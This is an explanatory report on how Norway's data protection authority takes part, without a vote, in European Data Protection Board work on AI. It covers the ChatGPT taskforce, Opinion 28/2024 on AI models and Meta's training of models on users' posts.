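# Norway's Data Protection Authority in European and Nordic cooperation on artificial intelligence

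## How Norway takes part in the European Data Protection Board without a vote

Datatilsynet is Norway's data protection authority, the public body that supervises how companies and public agencies use information about identifiable people. It is an independent agency under the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance. It handles complaints, carries out inspections and gives guidance, and it can order an organisation to change its practice or fine it. Much of the law it enforces, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes from the European Union, of which Norway is not a member. Datatilsynet has a seat but no vote on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, or the Board; Personvernrådet in Norwegian), where the authorities that enforce the GDPR across Europe agree on how to interpret it and settle disputes over cross-border cases.

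The Board has spent a growing part of its time on artificial intelligence since 2023, when it set up a taskforce on OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. It has since issued an opinion on AI models and dealt with a dispute over whether companies may train AI on what people post on social media. Datatilsynet also meets the other Nordic authorities every year, and their declarations now cover AI too. In the foreword to Datatilsynet's annual report for 2025, *Årsrapport for 2025*, director Line Coll writes that practically every case the authority receives touches on technology and AI in some way.

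### Why an EU regulation binds Norway

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's single market through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA). A new EU act applies there only after a joint committee of the EU and the three states adds it to the agreement, with any adaptations they settle on. The committee added the GDPR in Decision 154/2018. According to the factsheet kept by the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), to which the three states belong, the decision was adopted on 6 July 2018 and entered into force on 20 July, eight weeks after the regulation began to apply in the EU. Norway also needed its own statute. *Innstilling fra justiskomiteen om Lov om behandling av personopplysninger (personopplysningsloven)*, from the justice committee of the Norwegian parliament (Stortinget), summarises the bill, which turned the regulation into Norwegian law through an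 incorporation clause and added some national rules.

Norway sits on the Board under Decision 154/2018. The annex to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2018/893* (2018) contains an English draft of the decision. Liechtenstein's official gazette, the Liechtensteinisches Landesgesetzblatt, published the adopted text in German in July 2018, and the provisions correspond. Under the decision, the GDPR's references to member states and supervisory authorities also cover the three EFTA states and their authorities. Those authorities have the same rights and obligations on the Board as the EU ones, except that they cannot vote or stand for election as chair or deputy chair. A recital states that they also belong in the sub-groups and must get the information they need to take part effectively, including access to the Board's electronic systems. Their positions "shall be recorded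 separately by the Board".

The EEA normally works in two pillars. EU institutions supervise the EU states, and a separate EFTA Surveillance Authority supervises the three EEA states outside the EU, so that Norway is not bound by decisions of bodies it has not joined. The Board's binding decisions, however, apply directly to Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, which may therefore have to carry out a decision that it argued against and could not vote on. In a joint declaration to the decision that brought the GDPR into the EEA Agreement, the parties noted that the Board directs its decisions at national authorities and said that this sets no precedent for other EU acts.

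### What the Board decides, and whose votes count

The Board consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Its guidelines explain how to interpret the GDPR in general. It also gives opinions, either on a measure that a single authority plans to take or on a question of general application. Any authority, including Norway's, can request an opinion on a general question under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, and the Board then has eight weeks to adopt it, or fourteen if the matter is complex. When authorities disagree over a particular case, the Board can issue a decision that binds the authorities concerned.

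Under the April version of the EDPB's *Rules of Procedure* (2022), members are to seek consensus before they vote. If they fail, a proposal needs a simple majority of all members with voting rights, including those absent. With 27 national votes and the Supervisor's, that means 15 in favour. (In disputes over individual cases, the GDPR restricts the Supervisor's vote and requires a two-thirds majority at the first attempt.) An EU authority that abstains or is absent therefore has the same effect as one that votes against, while a Norwegian objection does not affect the count.

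The EEA members, meaning the authorities of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, cannot vote, but they have the right to express a position on every item that the Board discusses or votes on. The secretariat must record these positions in the minutes, separately from the vote. For the other members, the rules require only a summary of the discussion, the conclusions and the numerical result of any vote. Norway's view, on AI as on other matters, can therefore be easier to trace than that of an EU authority whose vote appears only in a total. A recorded position shows where Norway stood when the Board adopted a text, but not whether Norway changed the text.

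Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, the EEA members outside the EU, also have some smaller disadvantages on the Board. The Board refunds the travel costs of one representative per EU state but none for these three, and the secretariat does not translate their documents into English. They do not count towards the quorum. Three members can halt a written vote called by the chair, but only if all three have voting rights. However, the rules let any three "members of the Board" propose a new expert subgroup, so on that wording Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein could propose one together.

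### Where a member without a vote can act

Most of the work on a Board document happens well before the plenary, the meeting at which the members adopt it. The plenary gives a mandate either to an expert subgroup, which is a standing working group of the authorities' staff, or to a taskforce set up for a single matter. One or more authorities then act as rapporteur. They write the draft, incorporate the others' comments and present the result to the plenary. The rules do not reserve this role for voting members. If the subgroup cannot agree, a majority of those present can send the document to the plenary, together with the dissenting positions and the alternatives.

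The lead rapporteur also prepares the information note that the plenary works from. Under the best practices for plenaries that the EDPB (2025) adopted in December 2025, this note should set out concrete options and their strategic consequences, and the plenary should as far as possible avoid choosing between more than two options at a time. Whoever drafts the note therefore has a good deal of control over what the others vote on. This work requires staff time but no voting rights, and the influence it brings is probably the most valuable benefit of a seat for an authority without a vote.

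The plenary offers less opportunity to influence a document than the drafting stage. Documents on which the drafters agree are normally put to a single vote as a batch, but any participant can ask the chair to remove a draft from the batch so that the meeting debates it and votes on it separately. Opinions under Article 64(2), binding decisions and new guidelines should be kept out of the batch even if everyone agrees on them. Participants raise their signs to speak, and the chair may ask them to keep to two minutes. The EDPB wants comments in advance as far as possible, so that the meeting can concentrate on the points the drafters could not settle. These rights are not limited to members, because "participants" also include the European Commission and, for the items open to them, observers from outside the EU.

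Norway has more influence in individual cases, where its authority can object to another authority's draft decision. When a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main establishment becomes the lead authority, and the authorities whose residents are affected become concerned authorities. The lead authority investigates and sends the others a draft decision. They have four weeks to lodge a "relevant and reasoned" objection, for instance that the draft overlooks an infringement. If the lead authority accepts the objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others get two more weeks. If it rejects the objection, or considers it irrelevant or poorly reasoned, it must refer the dispute to the Board, which must issue a binding decision, as the EDPB explains in its guidelines on dispute resolution.

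A single objection from Datatilsynet can be enough to make the Board decide a question, although Datatilsynet has no vote on the decision. The objection needs to be well argued in writing because, barring exceptional circumstances, the Board considers only the documents that the authorities submitted before the referral and what the affected parties say when they exercise their right to be heard.

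This procedure takes time and depends on the lead authority producing a draft. In urgent cases, Article 66 of the GDPR allows a concerned authority to impose a provisional measure on its own territory for at most three months. If it thinks that final measures cannot wait, it may then ask the Board for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision, and it must explain the urgency. The Board has two weeks from when the file is complete to adopt the opinion or decision by simple majority.

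Datatilsynet did this in 2023 against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish authority was in the lead. At the turn of the year, following binding decisions by the Board, the Irish authority had ruled that Meta could not rely on its contract with users as the legal ground for behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements by tracking what people do. Meta then moved most of this advertising to legitimate interest, another ground that needs no consent. On 14 July Datatilsynet prohibited Meta from using either ground for behavioural advertising to people in Norway for three months from 4 August, and from 14 August it charged the company one million kroner for each day of non-compliance. Meta asked the Oslo District Court to stop the ban and lost. The ban applied only in Norway and was due to expire in early November, so in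 late September Datatilsynet asked the Board for an urgent binding decision. On 27 October the Board instructed the Irish authority to ban the practice on both grounds throughout the EEA within two weeks. Datatilsynet had thus obtained a Europe-wide ban on a central part of Meta's business without having a vote, although the voting members had to agree and the EU's Court of Justice had strengthened the case by ruling against Meta in a German dispute that July.

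### The effort, and what Datatilsynet says it achieves

The Meta case was an exception to Datatilsynet's ordinary work, which consists of meetings and other countries' files. Datatilsynet attended about 150 meetings of the Board's subgroups and working groups in 2024, or roughly three a week, according to its *Årsrapport for 2024*. Many had to be attended in person. The authority had 69 employees at the end of that year and follows nearly all of the groups. It describes the preparation as demanding because the meetings deal with questions of principle.

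The number of new cross-border cases has grown as well:

| Year | Concerned authority | Lead authority |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 178 | 16 |
| 2023 | 304 | 13 |
| 2024 | 373 | 17 |

Norway is a concerned authority in the great majority of its cases, as one would expect of a small country where few large international companies have their European base. It can therefore influence such companies mostly by responding to another authority's draft decision. The counts are rough, and Datatilsynet warns in its report for 2024 that authorities register cases in different ways and that the true figures are probably somewhat higher. The counts also measure how often a case affected people in Norway, and Datatilsynet may have commented or objected in only a few of the 373 cases in which it was concerned.

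Datatilsynet writes that it has built a solid position in the relevant international forums and helps to set the agenda for data protection internationally. It calls the work a good and necessary investment that has brought success in several important cases, but it does not identify those cases in its chapter on international work. The chapter's one example of drafting is the Board's 2024 opinion on "consent or pay", the model in which a platform lets users choose between paying a fee and accepting tracking. Datatilsynet says only that it took part in writing the opinion. Elsewhere in the report, it mentions working in subgroups on guidelines about children's data and about how the GDPR fits with the EU's law on digital services.

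The report is Datatilsynet's account of itself to the ministry that funds it. It is good evidence that Norway participated but weak evidence of influence, since it does not point to a passage that would have read differently without Norway. The consent-or-pay opinion is a better example than the report suggests. Datatilsynet asked the Board for it together with the Dutch authority and that of the German state of Hamburg. The question had become pressing because Meta introduced a consent-or-pay model in the autumn of 2023, just as the ban was coming. Datatilsynet can therefore take at least some credit for the Board dealing with the question when it did.

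International cooperation was one of the authority's four priority areas in 2024. It is not on the 2025 list, which now includes data sharing and AI. This does not necessarily mean that the authority is cooperating less. In her foreword to the 2025 report, Coll writes that people had grown more worried about large technology companies training AI models on their data, and that Datatilsynet had followed this up in its work with the Board.

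## The ChatGPT taskforce and its successor, 2023 to 2026

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of personal data through ChatGPT in Italy. It addressed the order to the American company OpenAI LLC, as Liguori and Foco (2023) explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, and the GDPR's lead authority system applies only to companies with an establishment there. Every national authority, including Datatilsynet, could therefore investigate OpenAI on behalf of people in its own country without waiting for another authority's draft decision.

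Germany's federal commissioner said that Germany could follow Italy, and Spain's authority announced a preliminary investigation on 13 April, according to Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force*. The Board set up its taskforce the same day. Under its founding statement, printed in the IET's *EU's data regulator sets up ChatGPT task force*, the group was to foster cooperation and exchange information on possible enforcement by the national authorities.

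The taskforce could compare findings and agree on common questions, but it could not investigate companies, issue orders or impose fines. In Italy those decisions stayed with the Garante. The Garante announced in *Garante privacy, limitazione provvisoria sospesa se OpenAI adotterà le misure richieste* that OpenAI had until 30 April to improve its information to users and non-users, respect their rights and settle the legal basis for training on users' data. ChatGPT was back in Italy by 29 April, after OpenAI let people exclude their data from training. The Garante said the review would continue within the taskforce, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

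### Datatilsynet and ChatGPT in 2023

There is no sign that Datatilsynet used its freedom to act against OpenAI in this period. The chapter on international work in Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2023* mentions neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT. It lists twelve Board groups in which the authority took part that year, including the subgroups on technology, enforcement and the GDPR's key provisions, but not the ChatGPT taskforce.

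The omission does not show that Datatilsynet stayed out of the ChatGPT taskforce, because Datatilsynet presents the list as one of expert groups and may have left out a temporary one, though the list does include a taskforce on fines. *AI, ChatGPT And The EDPB* (2024), by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes the ChatGPT taskforce as made up of every EU authority, so it is unclear whether Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein joined. Datatilsynet belonged to the Board that created the taskforce, but any work it did inside the taskforce is undocumented.

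Limited capacity may partly explain this. Nine lawyers and one technologist regularly attended the plenary and the expert groups in 2023. From mid-July to the end of the year, Datatilsynet recorded 1,708 hours on the case against Meta alone, which it equates to about one full working year.

Tobias Judin, who headed the authority's international section, publicly set out his concerns about the technology in Computer Weekly's *Norwegian data privacy experts sound alarm over generative AI*, published some time after the Norwegian Consumer Council's June 2023 report on the subject. Judin doubted that people knew companies were training models on their data. He said developers would argue that a model with unlimited uses needs all available data, and that this is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's rule that they collect no more than necessary. He added that if a model gives a false answer about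 someone and a website publishes it, the site's owner can correct the page, but the error remains "baked into the model".

Judin was speaking about generative AI in general and did not announce any finding against OpenAI. His points about lawfulness, transparency and accuracy also appear in the taskforce's report of May 2024, but authorities across Europe shared these concerns, so the overlap is weak evidence of Norwegian influence.

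Datatilsynet's practical work on generative AI consisted mostly of advising Norwegian organisations. In its regulatory sandbox, it helps selected projects comply with the law while they are still under development. Two of the four projects it chose in December 2023 concerned generative AI. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology wanted to examine the legal questions about using Microsoft's assistant Copilot on its own data, and the company Juridisk ABC was building a service to answer questions on employment law. The following March, Datatilsynet (2024) wrote in its AI strategy that AI was moving rapidly into all Norwegian organisations and that they needed to consider data protection from the start.

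### The vote of 16 January 2024

By the beginning of 2024 ChatGPT had several competitors, and the Board had to decide whether the taskforce should deal with them too. The agenda that the EDPB (2024) drew up for its meeting on 16 January combined confirmation of the taskforce's mandate with "work on generative AI". The minutes give the following count:

| | Keep to ChatGPT | Extend to other generative AI |
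|---|---|---|
| EU members, with a vote | 17 | 10 |
| EEA members, without a vote | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the two rows | 18 | 12 |

The vote was 17 to 10. The Irish newspaper Business Post reported it as 18 to 12 in *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of 'ChatGPT taskforce'*, which included the positions of the three EEA members, who cannot vote. Counting them would not have changed the result, since 17 votes exceeded the 15 needed and the other side would have had at most 13. The headline's reference to "powers" is also misleading, because the proposal would have widened the range of AI products that the authorities discussed together without giving the taskforce any authority over companies.

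Norway's position is unknown because the count gives the EEA positions by number, not by country. Datatilsynet may have been the one member that wanted to keep the narrow mandate or one of the two that wanted a wider one. Judin's comments covered generative AI as a whole, which might suggest that Datatilsynet wanted the wider mandate, but that is a guess. When the Board gives only numbers, Norway's position can be identified only if all three EEA members agree. In May 2024, all three supported an opinion on facial recognition at airports, which the EU members passed by 16 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *93rd Plenary meeting* (2024).

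The January meeting also defined the taskforce's work in more detail. The group was to exchange information about dealings with OpenAI and ongoing enforcement, help the authorities coordinate their public statements, and quickly identify issues that needed a common approach. The Board asked it to publish a report on its interim results.

In May the Board unanimously gave its technology and key provisions subgroups, rather than the taskforce, a mandate to work on generative AI more broadly. Datatilsynet had taken part in both subgroups in 2023 and had also been a rapporteur that year for the Board's guidelines on legitimate interest, the legal ground OpenAI relied on for training. The evidence of a Norwegian role is therefore better for the Board's general work on these questions than for the ChatGPT taskforce.

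### The report of May 2024

The taskforce presented its findings to the plenary on 23 May 2024. The chair stressed that this was not a report by the Board, which was "mainly providing a platform" for the authorities to work together. The members took note of the report, decided to publish it, and did so the next day. The report's views were preliminary, and each authority remained free to reach its own conclusions. National investigations were still under way, and the authorities described the findings as a common denominator, according to The Express Tribune's *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*.

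The *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) divides OpenAI's processing into five stages. The company collects training data, partly by web scraping (automatically copying material from public websites). It then filters and prepares the data, trains the model, and processes users' prompts to produce answers. Finally, it may use the prompts for further training. The earlier stages affect even people who have never used ChatGPT, while the later ones mainly concern its users.

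OpenAI relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis for the scraping and training. The authorities set out the test for this but did not decide whether OpenAI met it. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and people's rights must not outweigh it, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. Safeguards can tip this balance in the company's favour. OpenAI could, for example, define precisely what it collects, exclude sources such as public social media profiles, and delete or anonymise personal data before training.

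The GDPR sets stricter requirements for sensitive information, such as data about health or political opinions. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the authorities wrote that a company cannot assume the exception applies merely because the information is available online. They accepted that OpenAI could hardly examine every item in such a large collection, and pointed to filtering as a safeguard.

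The report appeared during a public debate in Norway about how developers could lawfully train language models. Some participants argued that consent was a better legal basis than legitimate interest, according to the IAPP's *AI development raises question of legal basis*. The Board discussed legitimate interest in more detail in its opinion on AI models that December.

The authorities considered it unfair for companies to shift their own risks onto the public. Anyone who offers a chatbot to everyone must expect some people to enter personal data about themselves or others. OpenAI therefore remains responsible for complying with the GDPR, even if its terms make users responsible for what they type.

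OpenAI may not have to notify everyone whose data it has scraped if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided it meets the GDPR's conditions for the exemption. But it has direct contact with its users and must tell them that it may train on what they write.

Accuracy was a harder problem because ChatGPT generates text from probabilities and can invent things, yet users are likely to believe what it writes about real people. The authorities wanted OpenAI to explain this clearly, but concluded that doing so was "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" and did not specify what would be. They also wanted people to have easy ways to access, correct and delete their data, and noted that OpenAI steered people towards deletion when correction was not technically possible.

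An annex contains a common questionnaire for authorities to send to OpenAI. It covers the legal basis for processing, transparency, security, how long the company keeps data and how people can exercise their rights. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reports that several authorities had sent it, but does not name them. There is no evidence that Datatilsynet was among them.

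By the time the report came out, the national authorities had lost much of their freedom to act. OpenAI had acquired an Irish establishment on 15 February 2024, which brought it under the lead authority system, with the Irish authority as the likely lead. Other authorities could still finish their existing cases, according to BABL AI's *EDPB Taskforce Report Highlights GDPR Compliance Issues for ChatGPT*.

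### The extension to AI enforcement

The Board widened the taskforce's remit a year after voting against doing so. It was again responding to a chatbot that the Garante had restricted on its own, this time one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 30 January 2025. On 11 February the Board's chair asked the members what they were doing about the service, and several authorities were looking into it. According to the minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), the members considered that the taskforce should cover AI enforcement in general and coordinate their work on DeepSeek. The minutes give no vote count and no separate EEA positions.

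At the same meeting the members decided to create a quick response team to coordinate urgent and sensitive matters. The team would not restrict any authority's power to act. The chair was to prepare a proposal with the secretariat and one other member. It is unclear whether the team ever started work, and the EDPB (2026) does not mention it in the taskforce section of its annual report for 2025.

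Datatilsynet attended the February meeting, but the minutes record no comment from it on DeepSeek. Apart from the attendance list, they mention Datatilsynet only in connection with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Board's main representative on ENISA's advisory group had recently left Datatilsynet, and the members appointed a German representative and a Greek alternate.

The successor is now called the Taskforce on Generative AI Enforcement, a narrower name than the "AI enforcement" used in the minutes. In 2025 its members exchanged information about investigations of companies without an establishment in Europe. The group also aims to help authorities coordinate their public statements. The EDPB does not identify the companies, the participating authorities or any result of these exchanges. Norway's authority may have contributed, but this is undocumented. The group's work in 2026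 is even harder to assess because the Board's annual report for that year is not due until 2027.

### A Norwegian complaint about ChatGPT

Because the group focuses on companies without a European establishment, its work largely excludes OpenAI, the company the Board originally set it up to deal with. A complaint from Norway followed the ordinary procedure instead. On 20 March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to Datatilsynet on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his children and tried to kill a third. Holmen wanted the authority to fine OpenAI, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

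noyb's *Complaint* (2025) names the American company OpenAI OpCo, LLC as the respondent and accuses it of breaching the accuracy principle, the same principle on which the taskforce had found OpenAI's warnings inadequate. noyb asked Datatilsynet to order the company to delete the defamatory output and adjust its model. The case raises the difficulty that Judin had described, because removing one false statement does not necessarily stop the model from producing it again.

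Datatilsynet sent noyb updates on 22 April and 9 May. According to noyb's case log, the Irish authority had become the lead by 30 June. This left Datatilsynet as a concerned authority, which could not decide the case itself. In about November 2026, twenty months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending, and the log had no entries after the Irish update.

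## Opinion 28/2024 and the training of AI on social media data

On 4 September 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Board for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models. The DPC pointed out that the national authorities had no common position on the underlying questions, according to the summary of its request in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). As Meta's lead authority, the DPC was already handling a large case of this kind. Meta had told it in March of a plan to train a language model on what adults share publicly on Facebook and Instagram, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*. The company put the plan on hold in June.

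The Irish authority asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. It also asked how a company can show that legitimate interest is a suitable legal ground for developing a model and for running it, and what happens to a model if its developer trained it unlawfully.

Whoever requests an Article 64(2) opinion largely decides what it covers. *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025), written by two members of the Board's secretariat, lists this as a limit of the format, along with tight deadlines and the difficulty of consulting the public. For Opinion 28/2024, the chair extended the deadline to fourteen weeks, and the Board finished about three days early. In that time, the Board held one stakeholder event, and the drafting team met the European Commission's AI Office.

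### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a company that can prove its model is anonymous needs no legal basis under the GDPR for running it. The Board avoided an all-or-nothing answer on whether AI models are anonymous, as Velli (2024) notes, and left the authorities to assess each model.

Models designed to reproduce personal data, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice, can never count as anonymous. Other models may still have "absorbed" personal data in their parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Such a model is not anonymous if someone can extract that data, even if nobody can read a name directly from the parameters.

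A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant. One is that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model. The other is that the model outputs such data in answer to queries, whether or not the user was looking for them. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Because both risks must be insignificant "for any data subject", a model trained on millions of people's posts could fail the test because of what it has memorised about a few of them.

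A model that anyone can download needs stronger protection than one that only a company's employees can access. Filters on a chatbot's answers reduce the risk from queries, but they may do nothing against a person who has the model itself. The Board also suggests that authorities examine how the developer chose its sources, whether it removed unnecessary personal data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. Developers should test their models against known attacks, including membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Passing these tests is evidence that a model resists the attacks tested, but not that it resists others.

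None of these measures is compulsory or decisive on its own. But the company must document its claim, and if the authority cannot confirm that the measures worked, it may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

### Relying on legitimate interest

The ChatGPT taskforce had already outlined the three-part test for legitimate interest. Opinion 28/2024 adds detail to the test but contains no finding that any company has passed it.

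The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. The Board's examples of interests that may qualify include developing a chatbot to assist users, so most AI developers will probably pass this step.

The processing must also be necessary, meaning that it serves the stated purpose and that there is no less intrusive way to achieve it just as effectively. If the company could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data, it is not allowed to use personal data. Otherwise, the authority should pay particular attention to how much personal data the company uses.

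Finally, the authority weighs the company's interest against the interests of the people whose data it uses. Benefits to those people, such as easier access to services, count in the company's favour. Their loss of control over their data and the risk that a model reveals something harmful count against it. Indiscriminate collection may also make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves.

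Much depends on what people could reasonably expect when they shared their data. Relevant factors include whether they made the information public, what privacy settings the service offered and whether they had any relationship with the company. Mentioning the processing in a privacy policy does not by itself make people expect it.

If the balance goes against the company, it can try to change the outcome with extra safeguards, which must go beyond what the GDPR already requires. For example, the GDPR gives people a right to object on grounds relating to their own situation, so an opt-out that requires no reasons and is offered before training starts counts as one. The company can also replace names and email addresses with invented ones, wait between collecting data and using them, or delete data on request even where the law does not require it. Companies that scrape the web can respect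 signals on websites that the content should not be used for AI.

### Models trained unlawfully, and the questions left open

An authority that finds that a model was trained unlawfully can fine the developer or order it to delete data. If deleting part of the dataset is impossible, the order may extend to the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate.

The effect of a breach during training on later use is less clear. When the developer itself runs a model that still contains personal data, the Board calls for a case-by-case assessment. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for this later use, it can expect the earlier breach to count against it.

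Where an organisation runs a model that another developed, the authority should ask whether the organisation checked how the model was made, for example whether the data came from a leak or whether a court or authority had already found an infringement. The check should be more thorough if using the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data. Norwegian organisations that use foreign models may well be expected to make such checks. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the Board does not regard such a declaration as conclusive.

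If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not affect whether running it is lawful. The developer can still face sanctions for the training, and the GDPR applies to anyone who collects new personal data through the model. A developer that has trained unlawfully has a strong incentive to claim anonymity, so the demand for documentation is important.

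The Board did not analyse several provisions that matter for social media. One is the prohibition on processing sensitive data without a specific exception. The opinion cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items, the prohibition covers the whole set if one item is sensitive and no exception applies. Another provision concerns whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. People post holiday pictures to show them to their friends, which is a different purpose from training a language model. The opinion also does not analyse automated decisions, impact assessments or data protection by design.

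The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Unboxing the EDPB opinion on AI models* (2024) notes that some of the most pressing questions remain unanswered and that national approaches could diverge significantly. It attributes this partly to how the questions reached the Board and argues that more definite answers would have been unwise while the technology was changing so fast. That is a fair defence on anonymity, since methods of extracting data keep improving. It is less convincing on sensitive data, where the Board could have said more about the ruling it cited.

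### Norway's support, and its uncertain part in the drafting

The Board adopted the opinion at an online meeting on 17 December 2024, with 26 EU members in favour, one against and one abstaining. The minutes of the EDPB's *100th Plenary meeting* (2025) also record that the two EEA members present were in favour, without naming them. The attendance list includes Iceland and Norway but not Liechtenstein, so Datatilsynet must have supported the opinion.

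The list may not name everyone who took part in the vote. It also omits Latvia, although the 28 recorded votes account for every member with a vote. Latvia may have voted through another member, or the secretariat may have left it out by mistake. For the EEA members, however, the number in the minutes matches the number of names on the list, so the conclusion about Norway seems safe.

At the meeting, the members added text to the draft on the possible need to process personal data to avoid bias and errors, and amended the passages on reasonable expectations and on developers that run their own unlawfully trained models. They also welcomed an opening statement on the benefits of AI. The minutes do not attribute any of these changes to a particular authority.

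It is less clear whether Datatilsynet helped to write the opinion. The technology and key provisions subgroups prepared it, and the chair thanked the drafting team without naming its members. Datatilsynet was still active in the key provisions group in 2024, so it could comment on the draft at least there. But in the international chapter of its report for that year, Datatilsynet mentions helping to write only one opinion, on "consent or pay", and its section on AI training does not mention Opinion 28/2024. If Datatilsynet had been one of the main authors, it would probably have told its ministry.

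### Meta's first attempt, in 2024

Meta originally planned for its new terms to take effect on 26 June 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Plan To Train AI With EU, UK User Data Spurs Complaints*. On 6 June, noyb (2024) sent the Irish authority a 36-page complaint. The Norwegian Consumer Council, a publicly funded body that represents consumers, joined noyb in filing a complaint with Datatilsynet on 13 June, as reported in The Star's *Meta hit with complaint in Norway for training AI on user data* (2024).

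The complainants argued that Meta had no valid legal ground for the training. They also objected to the opt-out, which the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Meta’s use of personal content for AI training* says Meta had made "deliberately cumbersome by using deceptive design patterns and vague wording". Datatilsynet could not give a final ruling on the complaint because the Irish authority was the lead authority. It could in principle have used its urgent powers, as it had against Meta's advertising the year before, but the urgency disappeared when Meta announced its pause on 14 June, the day after the complaint.

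Many Norwegians contacted Datatilsynet about the plan. The authority published a guide to objecting and changing the settings on various services, which became the most-read article on its website that year, with almost 250,000 views. The site had about 7.6 million unique page views in 2024, so the guide may have accounted for roughly one in thirty of them. Publishing the guide was probably the quickest way for a small authority to help many people, though the view count does not measure how many readers objected.

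Datatilsynet writes that it also took up the matter internationally and that Meta postponed its plans after broad international pressure. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025) attributes the pause to problems the Irish authority had identified. Both accounts can be true, since other authorities can influence what the lead authority asks of a company, but neither shows how much Norway contributed.

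### The test applied to Meta and LinkedIn

Meta resumed the project in April 2025 and announced that it would use public posts and comments from adults in the EU's 27 member states. Tobias Judin of Datatilsynet understood that this also included Norway, but found Meta somewhat unclear on the point, according to Digi.no's *Datatilsynet bekymret over Meta-trening av KI-modeller i Europa*. Datatilsynet was concerned about the training and was working on the case with other authorities.

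Meta argued that its models needed European material to understand the continent's languages, humour and local references. It also said the Board's opinion had affirmed that Meta's original approach met its legal obligations. That claim was overstated, because the Board had not assessed Meta or any other company, though it had confirmed that a company may rely on legitimate interest for AI training if it passes the test.

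Meta's interest is probably legitimate. It wants to build chatbots and other AI features, and the Board gives a chatbot as an example of a legitimate interest. Critics could argue that Meta describes the purpose too broadly. In a letter to Meta in May 2025, the Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) disputed the company's reliance on legitimate interest and noted that Meta did not distinguish between its products.

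Necessity is harder to show. Posts from Norwegian users are a good source of everyday Norwegian, which supports Meta's case, but a model can learn the language without learning who wrote what. Meta would therefore have to show why it could not use fewer posts, or remove names and other identifying details from them. The training covered existing content as well as new posts, according to *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025), published on Iceland's public services portal, Ísland.is. The amount of data is therefore very large.

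In the balancing test, it helps Meta that the posts were public and written by adults, and that the company could contact its users directly. But many users had posted years before anyone offered chatbots of this kind, and the assessment under the GDPR depends on what people could expect when the company collected the data. Users also write about other people and post pictures of them. Someone without an account may not know that this material exists and has no account settings through which to object. In its 2023 ruling against Meta, the Court of Justice accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override users' rights, given the scale of the processing and that users could not reasonably expect it. The case concerned data for personalised advertising, so it does not settle the question of AI training, but it is probably the critics' best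 legal argument.

Safeguards could change the outcome of the balancing test, and Meta adopted more of them in 2025 than it had proposed the year before. After talks with the Irish authority, it simplified its objection form, gave longer notice and added filters to both the training data and the model's answers. Users could object at any time, according to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). However, an objection made after training does not remove what a model has already learned. The Icelandic portal therefore urged people to object as soon as possible.

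The Hamburg authority also named Meta's language model Llama among the products the data would help train. Meta had made versions of Llama available for anyone to download. If it did the same with a model trained on European posts, Meta would find it harder to prove that the model was anonymous, because outsiders could examine it without going through Meta's filters.

A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne on 12 May to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, finding in a preliminary assessment that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Meta began the training on 27 May. The Irish authority asked the company to report in October on how well its safeguards were working.

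Meta was thus able to go ahead with the training, although with better safeguards than in its first plan. The Irish authority had handled the matter mainly through talks with the company. This may have produced improvements faster than a formal case, but it left Datatilsynet without a draft decision to object to. Datatilsynet could only offer comments and hope that the Irish authority would use them.

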